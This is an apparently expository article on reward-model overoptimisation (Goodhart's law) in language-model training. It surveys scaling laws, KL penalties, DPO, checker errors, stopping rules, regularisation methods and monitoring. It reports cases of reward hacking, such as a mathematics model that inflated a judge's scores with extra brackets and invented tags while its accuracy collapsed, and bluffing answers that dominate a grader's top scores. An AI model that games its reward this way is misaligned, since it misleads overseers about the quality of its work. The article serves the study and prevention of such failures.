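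If errors in the proxy are independent of true quality, selecting for a higher proxy score cannot push the average true quality below its starting point, however heavy the errors' tails are. A better answer is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass any required score, so selection never favours the worse answer. The average declines in this model only by losing its earlier gain, as answers with large favourable errors replace good ones.

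### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers often train an assistant against a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons to score answers. They usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting policy, hoping to keep the assistant's answers in the range that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa and colleagues show that this protection fails if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

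Take the heavy-tailed distribution from the sampling example, where the chance of a reward above x is x⁻³. Change the policy so that 1% of its answers have rewards above 1,000. Those answers average 1,500, so the average reward rises by about 15. Before the change, they came up once in a billion draws, and the KL divergence is

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99 \ln 0.99 \approx 0.15 \text{ nats}$$

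If one answer in 100,000 has a reward above a million instead, the average reward still rises by about 15, but the KL is only 0.0003 nats. The rewards of these rare answers grow faster than the KL needed to make them more common. If the high rewards are errors, the user gains almost nothing, since nearly all the answers are the same as before.

This trick does not work with normally distributed scores, because the gain is then at most σ√(2KL), which is small when the KL is tiny. Kwa and colleagues therefore checked which case applies to two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token strings with both models and used the larger one, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 texts by a chat model. The rewards for the chat model's texts were approximately normal, as were the smaller model's rewards for random strings. The distribution of Starling's rewards for random strings was ambiguous but consistent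 with a light tail.

They also searched directly for strings that Starling overrated. If the chat model gave the best one they found in 1% of its answers, the average reward would rise by less than 0.03, and the KL would be about 13 nats because the model would almost never write that string by itself. The search therefore found nothing close to an enormous error at a small KL, though it covered only a minute fraction of the possible strings.

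### When the error depends on quality

Light-tailed, independent errors cannot make the true objective fall, but it does fall in experiments. Of these two assumptions about the errors, independence is the most likely to be wrong. A reader who reviewed *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post with the same basic model, called independence implausible because people usually worry about proxies that behave differently in different domains.

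A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose 99% of an assistant's answers are honest, with true values that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 10. An automatic grader scores them exactly right. The other 1% are bluffs worth −20 to the user. The grader is also right about bluffs on average, but its scores for them have a standard deviation of 30. All the scores within each group are normally distributed. Now keep only the answers that reach a minimum score:

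| Minimum score | Answers that pass | Bluffs among them | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 1% | 14.9 |
| 20 | 2.3% | 4% | 22.0 |
| 30 | 0.18% | 26% | 18.9 |
| 40 | 0.026% | 88% | −12.5 |
| 50 | 0.010% | nearly 100% | −19.8 |

The errors average zero in both groups and have light tails, yet strict selection leaves the user much worse off than no selection, because bluffs have more variable scores and so dominate the top scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme version in which the tail of the error gets thicker as the true value gets worse. The average true value then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter, even though the error averages zero at every true value.

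### Measuring the decline with a gold model

Tracking how a true objective falls takes many measurements, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, therefore replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used these scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing.

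In the main experiments, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers. The researchers optimised it against each proxy by best-of-n and, separately, by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Among a hundred, the proxy scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model scored it −0.34. Among 30,000, the proxy's top answer was about a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model is therefore fallible too, and the experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model rather than from human judgement. Gold scores for single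 questions fluctuate like this, but their averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold gains fit these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Each method has its own α and β, which also depend on the proxy. The square root is a natural choice because the largest possible gain from a perfect, normally distributed score is proportional to it. In terms of KL, the law for best-of-n is

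$$R = \alpha\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The first term flattens as KL grows, while the harm from the second term grows by the same amount with every nat. Without the second term, the gold score would keep rising, but more and more slowly.

### Where the two laws peak

At a peak, the derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n,

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

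The gain is back to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta - \beta\ln d = 0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R = \beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

Here the gain is back to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.72 times the distance of the peak.

We can compare the shapes by setting α to 1 in both laws and choosing β = 0.184 for best-of-n and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning, so that both curves peak at d = 2.72 with a gain of 1.36.

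| d | KL (nats) | Gain, best-of-n law | Gain, reinforcement learning law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| 5.4 | 29.5 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 7.4 | 54.6 | −2.7 | 0 |

The best-of-n curve bends twice as sharply at its peak as the reinforcement learning curve, so a small overshoot loses about twice as much. But best-of-n is unlikely to go far past the peak in practice. According to the usual KL formula, it would need about 4,400 draws to reach the peak and about 18 trillion to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because its KL keeps growing as training continues.

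The slope of the law for reinforcement learning is α − β − β ln d, which becomes infinite as d approaches zero, so the formula implies an impossibly high initial rate of improvement. The constant α is the gain at d = 1, not the initial rate. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which gives a finite initial slope, but the new formula extrapolated much worse.

### Testing the laws

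The strongest test of the best-of-n formula was a forecast. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the gold scores followed the formula well. But although n rose sixtyfold, d rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2, so the test provides little evidence about much larger values of d.

The formulas predict that the true objective will decline without limit, so they must eventually fail if it has a lowest possible value. The proxy scores were harder to model than the gold scores. They looked roughly proportional to d, but a straight line did not fit well enough to extrapolate.

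The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, one value of α worked for every size, and only β varied. A small change in β can change the peak a lot. In the worked example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the largest gain from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance, and the constants varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold score. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner.

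Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same result, both while the gold score was rising and while it was falling. KL grows roughly as the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but roughly as the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing either score. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

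They attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues likewise think that the errors depended on true quality, because the open reward models they tested had light tails. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

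The gold scores could help decide between these explanations. Errors that are independent of quality can erase the whole gain but cannot push the average gold score below the starting policy's. A drop below that score, with enough measurements to rule out chance, would show that the errors depend on quality, at least if the optimiser simply favours answers with higher proxy scores.

### Training without a separate reward model

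Some newer methods, called direct alignment algorithms, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting policy as the baseline. The lack of a separate proxy to exploit does not necessarily protect these methods from overoptimisation.

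In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct alignment algorithms can also overoptimise. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 comparisons. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of KL penalty. As a stand-in for the true objective, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

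The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. In the 6.9-billion-parameter models with weak KL penalties, it peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. The largest was less prone to overoptimisation, and its win rate showed little or no decline with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' logarithmic law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as d increases, but don't show that direct alignment follows the logarithmic law in particular.

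Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that very different policies can fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the starting policy gives A and B equal probability. One person in the data preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody judged C. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives A and B equal probability. A policy that gives A and B 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, even if C is nonsense. In a toy experiment with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

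For a model of a given size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy in predicting preferences was clearly related to the win rate, so these statistics were little help in predicting the decline. Penalising long answers changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent the decline. GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge, so these results, like those of the gold-model experiments, measure a decline in a stand-in for human judgement.

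### How much the comparisons can support

Even a developer who makes perfect use of the comparisons can learn only so much from them. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the gain from the number of comparisons M and the KL budget K:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

In the model, the true values of all possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each answer is a suitable reply to a given prompt with probability p, so comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for another when p is higher.

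The limit from K is σ√(2K), as already derived for a perfect score. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM on average suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected value is the average. Even with perfect knowledge of the answers in the data, the policy can do no better than choose the best suitable one, or an average answer if all the suitable ones are worse than average.

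Let Z be the gain from that ideal choice. For any positive t, the quantity e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(tV) over the suitable answers in the data, where V is an answer's value above the average. The expected value of e^(tV) is e^(t²σ²/2), so

$$t\,E[Z] \le \ln E\!\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le \ln(1 + 2pM) + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by t and minimising the right-hand side over t gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The proof does not depend on how the developer trains the proxy, or even on whether a proxy exists.

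The logarithm and the square root together make extra data remarkably unproductive:

| pM | Limit on the gain (in σ) | KL at which data become the limit (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.94 | 12.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39 | 14.5 |

Raising pM from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the limit by only 11%. Doubling the limit from its value at 10,000 would require a pM of about 80 quadrillion.

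Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer could get fairly close to the limit. With M comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among roughly √(2M) answers, which is enough to rank them, and then choose the best suitable one. As the data and the KL budget grow, this scheme achieves at least about 71% of the limit. This also holds when the comparisons are noisy, because each answer is compared with many others and the errors average out.

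### Testing the limit

The experiments followed the gold-model design on a larger scale. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The datasets ranged from 600 comparisons to 300,000, with the largest containing 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. For each trained proxy, Aouad and colleagues measured the gold gain on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each prompt, and recorded the highest gain across all values of n.

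They then fitted these peaks with a constant plus a multiple of some function of M. The table gives R², the share of the variation each function explains. Tilting is an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights the sampled answers by an exponential of the proxy score.

| Proxy and method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
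| 0.6 billion, best-of-n, noisy preferences | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, best-of-n, noisy preferences | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the noisy runs, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's true preference, but the pattern still held. The results clearly favour a logarithmic function over √M or M. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm is much weaker. The two fit the smallest proxy about equally well, though statistical tests favoured the square root of the logarithm for the larger proxies without noise.

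The square root of the logarithm and the plain logarithm are nearly proportional over the range of the data. If the two functions agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a further hundredfold increase, to 30 million, would add about 59% of the gain made between those points under the square root of the logarithm, and about 74% under the plain logarithm. A test at that scale would separate them more clearly.

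The fits test the shape of the curve rather than the exact limit, because the constant and the multiplier are chosen freely and p is not measured. The gold scores were also not normally distributed. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions had longer tails of bad answers than of good ones. The pattern therefore seems to hold even when the data depart somewhat from the model.

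### A plateau without a decline

Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), a larger KL budget neither raises nor lowers the limit set by the number of comparisons. A developer who used the data perfectly could stay at this plateau however large the budget became. Aouad and colleagues cite experimental evidence of overoptimisation, but the decline in the true objective does not follow from their theorem.

The proxy in their proof scores each answer by its expected true value, given all the comparisons. Raising the average proxy score therefore raises the expected true value by the same amount, so optimising harder never does harm on average.

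The grader in the bluffing example lacks this property. A score of 50 almost always belongs to a bluff, so an answer with that score has an expected true value of about −19, compared with about 26 for an answer with a score of 30. A grader that accounted for bluffs would rank the second answer far above the first, and selecting for its revised scores would not lower the average true value. The decline occurs because the original grader's highest scores are the most likely to be wrong, an error that the limit of Aouad and colleagues does not include.

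## Deciding when to stop

If the true objective rises and then falls, the best place to stop is the peak, where one more step would do as much harm as good. Write b(t) for the rate at which optimisation adds to the true objective and h(t) for the rate at which it does harm. The net gain after T steps is

$$G(T) = \int_0^T \left[b(t) - h(t)\right]dt$$

and it peaks when the benefit rate has fallen to the level of the harm rate, so that b(T) = h(T). The harm can include the cost of computation, if the developer can express it in the same units. The peaks of Gao and colleagues' two laws follow from the same rule.

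Suppose the harm rate is a constant 0.01 per step, while the benefit rate starts at 1 and initially falls by 0.1 per step. If the benefit rate decays exponentially, then

$$e^{-0.1T} = 0.01 \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \frac{\ln 100}{0.1} \approx 46$$

If it decays as 1/(1 + 0.1t) instead, then

$$1 + 0.1\,T = 100 \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = 990$$

The two benefit rates start at the same level and with the same slope, but the best stopping times differ by a factor of about 21. The net gains are:

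| Stop after | Exponential decay | Decay as 1/(1 + 0.1t) |
|---|---|---|
| 46 steps | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| 200 steps | 8.0 | 28.4 |
| 990 steps | 0.1 | 36.2 |

Stopping at 46 steps loses more than half of the possible gain if the decay is slow, and continuing to 990 steps loses nearly all of it if the decay is exponential. A developer who doesn't know which form the decay takes could stop at 200 steps and get at least about 80% of the best result in either case.

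A developer who can measure the true objective during the run doesn't have to choose in advance. By step 46 the benefit rates are 0.01 and 0.18, so the true objective is still clearly rising in the second case. The exact stopping step also matters little, because net gain is nearly flat around its peak. With exponential decay, stopping anywhere between steps 32 and 74 gives a net gain within 2% of the best. The form of decay matters most when measurements are rare or the developer has to pay for the computation beforehand.

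### At most one turning point

Stopping when the true objective starts to fall is a mistake if it would later recover and pass its old peak. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a theorem that rules this out for certain methods that select among a model's answers. Let u again be an answer's position from 0 to 1, here ranked by proxy score, and let r(u) be the average true reward at that position. With best-of-n, the expected true reward is

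$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

Khalaf and colleagues conclude that the expected true reward rises throughout, falls throughout or changes direction exactly once as pressure increases, provided the theorem's three conditions hold. The first two apply to the optimisation method. More pressure must shift probability steadily towards higher proxy scores, and the proportional change in an answer's probability must increase with its score. The third is that the true reward must have upper and lower limits. Best-of-n meets the first two conditions, and so does their own variant, best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers each time.

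This conclusion is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between positions 0.4 and 0.7 and for those above 0.99, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward is 0.31 for one draw, 0.35 for two, 0.12 for ten and 0.63 for a hundred, so it rises, falls and then rises again. The proof relies on a result about the average of a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with n.

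For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if r(u) itself changes direction at most once. To see this, integrate f by parts and differentiate with respect to n:

$$f'(n) = \int_0^1 r'(u)\,(-\ln u)\,u^n\,du$$

Suppose r rises until position c and then falls. Dividing the integral for f′ by cⁿ doesn't change its sign, and it turns uⁿ into (u/c)ⁿ. As n grows, this factor shrinks for u < c, where r′ is positive, and grows for u > c, where r′ is negative. The integral divided by cⁿ therefore keeps falling, so once f′ is negative, it stays negative.

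For example, let the true reward be

$$r(u) = u - u^{100}$$

This follows the proxy closely up to about the 95th percentile and then drops to zero at the very top. The expected true reward is

$$f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+100}$$

which is 0.49 for one draw, peaks at 0.82 for ten, and is back to 0.49 for a hundred.

To find the peak in practice, Khalaf and colleagues generate a set of answers, score them with both the proxy and the true reward, and convert the proxy scores to percentiles. Their program, HedgeTune, then solves

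$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

for n. The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below position e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 10, more draws make answers above about the 90th percentile more likely and all others less likely. At the peak, the true reward gained from the first group equals the true reward lost from the second, which is the stopping rule again.

The method needs true scores only once, but the sample must include the answers that cause the decline. A sample of 10,000 will probably miss a flaw that affects one answer in a million. If r(u) has more than one peak, the equation may have several solutions, and the developer would have to compare them.

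Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer form of selection, which picks one of the n answers at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with its proxy score. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more draws, soft selection at its best setting gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the answer with the highest proxy score.

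### When the checker accepts wrong answers

In reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, the developer may have no true scores at all, only a record of which answers the checker accepted. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this case for a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is p(1 − q), and it changes at the speed

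$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p(1-q) = (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

The first term is the correctness gained from higher acceptance, and the second is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted answers is wrong. Training should stop when the two are equal. Suppose the checker accepts half the answers and a fifth of those are wrong. If each step raises the acceptance rate by one percentage point and the share of accepted answers that are wrong by two, correctness gains 0.8 points and loses 1, a net fall of 0.2 points, while the reward rises.

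Whether the wrong share grows depends on how the answers are connected inside the model. Take a model with three possible answers, one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected, and give each its own adjustable score in a softmax. In Moya and colleagues' equations, the logarithm of the odds that an accepted answer is wrong then changes at the speed

$$p\,(1-p)\,(2q-1)$$

Errors become more common only if they already outnumber correct answers, because the more common answer receives more reward and grows faster. But in a real network the answers share weights, so a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more, an effect Moya and colleagues call leakage.

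In simulations of simple choice problems where leakage was possible, correctness and reward rose together when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The same training method and kind of checker can therefore produce steady improvement, a peak or immediate harm.

The training record can't show which of these is happening. The checker's verdicts, and everything computed from them, would be the same if all the accepted answers were correct, so any alarm based only on this record will go off just as often in a harmless run as in a harmful one. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The proof doesn't apply when a developer reads some of the answers, because reading them provides information that isn't in the record.

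They then allowed audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Their correction pushes the weights away from the errors the audits find, after removing any part of the push that would change how fast acceptance grows. Because acceptance still grows at the same rate, any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

To test this, they trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence by given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When every accepted answer was audited, 97.2% of test answers were correct, and when a quarter were audited, 95.2% were. Partial auditing probably worked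 so well because the errors were similar, since copying the hint was the obvious shortcut. Errors that each appear only once would be harder to correct this way.

### Stopping by angle

A developer with no true scores can still set a safe stopping point if they can say how wrong the proxy might be. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to find that point. It represents a policy as a list of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that situation. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of frequencies, and there is an angle between the proxy and the true reward.

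The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Inside the solid, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to move in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between their two directions is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it. The proxy still rises, but more slowly, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, and the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy. The least favourable true reward then lies at an angle φ + θ to the movement, so it starts to fall when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. This is the same as

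$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$$

The proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so the developer should stop when this gain drops below sin θ times its value in the unobstructed direction. If the angle is at most 10 degrees, training can continue until the proxy is rising at 17% of that rate. The threshold rises to 50% for a limit of 30 degrees and 87% for a limit of 60 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Without the rule, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented the decline every time, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. Because the rule has to prevent a decline in every possible true reward within the angle, it often stops while the actual one is still rising.

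Protection also depends on setting the right limit for the angle, and the developer would need some expert judgements or other true scores to estimate it. The frequencies are also hard to calculate for language models, because there are far too many possible situations to list, although sampling could give a noisy estimate.

### Delaying the decline or raising the peak

Instead of choosing when to stop, a developer can change the training so that the decline comes later or the peak is higher. Comparing results at the end of training may not distinguish the two. In the example with exponential decay, the net gain peaks at 9.4 and has fallen to 6.0 by step 400. A method that only halves the speed of the whole process has a gain of 8.0 at step 400, so it looks a third better, although its peak is still 9.4. Such a delay doesn't help a developer who can recognise the peak, but it gives one who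 can't more time before serious harm.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in their experiments had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. In other settings, the penalty can do more. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method also subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the proxy, where a slight change in the weights would lose much of the score. They argue that such peaks are often flaws in the proxy, because true quality tends to change more smoothly.

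They trained assistants of three sizes against reward models and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. The comparison is therefore closer to one between the runs at their peaks. The table shows how often the judge, GPT-4.1 Nano, preferred the assistant's answers to reference answers.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
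| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Both penalties raised the best value reached at every model size. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty, which gave the penalised runs more chances to do well than the runs without a penalty, but the differences for the largest model look too big for tuning to explain.

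In their most dramatic result, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on school mathematics using scores from another language model. Its accuracy on test answers fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% at the end, because it had learned to raise its scores by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The final accuracy was 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. These figures don't show the unpenalised run's peak accuracy, so part of the advantage may come from delaying the collapse. When an exact rule checked the answers instead, the gradient penalty raised the final accuracy only from 72.9% to 75.7%.

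The gradient penalty adds little computing time. In one set-up, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. However, a proxy can also be wrong over a broad, flat region, where the penalty could even push optimisation towards the error.

It did much worse in a preliminary study by Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics prompts that contained a loophole, and measured the true reward without the loophole. Their method, trusted-direction projection, begins with brief supervised training on clean data. It finds the main directions in which this training changes each layer's output, then removes anything outside those directions from every later update. The rank is the number of directions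 it keeps.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The projection clearly delayed the decline, and no decline of any size had appeared by the end of the second pass. The evidence that it raised the peak is much weaker. If each measurement used one answer to each of the 1,498 held-out problems, its standard error is about 0.013. Taking the highest point of a noisy curve also exaggerates the peak, so the improvement from 0.505 to 0.541 could be partly luck. The gradient penalty may have failed here because the loophole was broad rather than sharp, or because the penalty's settings didn't suit the task.

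An older approach makes the proxy more cautious. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random starting points. They scored each answer using either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, so an answer scores highly only if all five models rate it well. If each model independently had a 20% chance of overrating a bad answer, all five would do so only about three times in 10,000. But models trained on the same data are likely to share some errors, which the ensemble can't remove.

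With best-of-n, neither cautious score led to overoptimisation in up to 12,500 draws, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. A plain average of the five models did lead to overoptimisation with those wrong labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores alone reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The ensemble therefore did more than delay the decline, but it required training and running five reward models instead of one.

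### Checks during a run

The most useful check is a better measure of the true objective that plays no part in training. This check can take little compute if a larger model supplies the measure. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and score them with both the proxy and the gold model. That is about 0.2 seconds per answer, so one GPU would take less than four minutes for 1,000 answers. A human expert who spent five minutes on each of those 1,000 answers would need 83 hours.

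When a success rate near 50% is measured on 1,000 answers, its standard error is 1.6 percentage points. A fall between two such measurements has to be about 4.5 points to stand out from the noise. If the true success rate drops by one point every 100 steps, a fall that large takes about 450 steps. A developer who saves copies of the model during training can return to an earlier one, so late detection wastes computation but needn't lower the quality of the final model.

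Choosing among the copies introduces another error. If 20 copies are equally good and the developer measures each with separate answers, the one with the highest score will look about 3 points better than it is. Measuring the chosen copy again with another 1,000 answers removes this bias.

The second check is to track the proxy alongside the better measure. The training and held-out rewards compared earlier can't be used for this, because the same program scores both. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which a change to the prompt raised a judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had copied vocabulary that the judge rewarded, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A developer looking only for a decline would have missed the problem, because neither measure fell.

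The decision to stop should depend on whether the true objective is still improving, rather than on the size of the gap between it and the proxy. As Wahi notes, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Even a widening gap can be harmless. In the earlier example where half the proxy's gain was noise, the gap grew with every extra draw while the true value kept rising. A widening gap is a reason to measure the true objective more often, although this adds to the cost.

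A flat proxy does not prove safety either. In Deng and colleagues' ordinary run, the proxy levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, but the true reward fell to zero by the end of the second pass. Moya and colleagues' equations suggest one reason. Let x be the share of answers that the checker still rejects. For given sensitivities to the weights, acceptance rises at a rate proportional to x², but the log odds that an accepted answer is wrong can rise at a rate proportional to x. As x shrinks, the growth in acceptance therefore slows much more than the shift towards errors.

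Suppose both constants of proportionality are 1 and half the accepted answers are wrong when acceptance is 90%. When acceptance reaches 99%, the odds of an error are ten times higher, and the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct has fallen from 45% to 9%. This is only an illustration, because real sensitivities change during training, but most of the damage could go unnoticed while acceptance rises from 90% to 99%.

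The developer therefore has to keep checking after the proxy levels off. A sample of 1,000 answers is enough to detect a large decline, but correcting the decline requires auditing far more answers. In a run the size of Cheng and colleagues', with 8,192 answers per step, auditing a quarter of the answers the checker accepts would mean 2,048 audits per step if it accepted them all, or about 700,000 over 350 steps. A slower, more accurate program might manage that many, but human experts could not.

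## When progress adds to the pressure: returns to AI research

In the cases so far, the optimisation pressure came from outside the thing being optimised. Research can be different, because better technology can increase the effort that goes into improving it further. For example, an AI company can use its latest language model to write the code for training the next one. Progress then adds to the pressure, which may offset the decay term.

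Economists often describe research with this rate equation:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

In this model, technology grows at the rate k S^λ A^(−β), where A is the level of technology, S is the research effort and k is a constant. The growth rate is the fraction by which A rises per unit of time. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice the growth, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The term A^(−β) represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth that the same effort produces.

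With constant effort, A eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/β), a power law without a ceiling, like the earlier one for thickening ice.

Now suppose that effort rises in proportion to technology, and choose units so that S = A. The growth rate becomes kA^(λ−β), so everything depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is below 1, growth slows as technology improves. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth accelerates. When λ and β differ, the solution is

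$$A = \left(A_0^{\,\beta-\lambda} + (\beta-\lambda)\,k\,t\right)^{1/(\beta-\lambda)}$$

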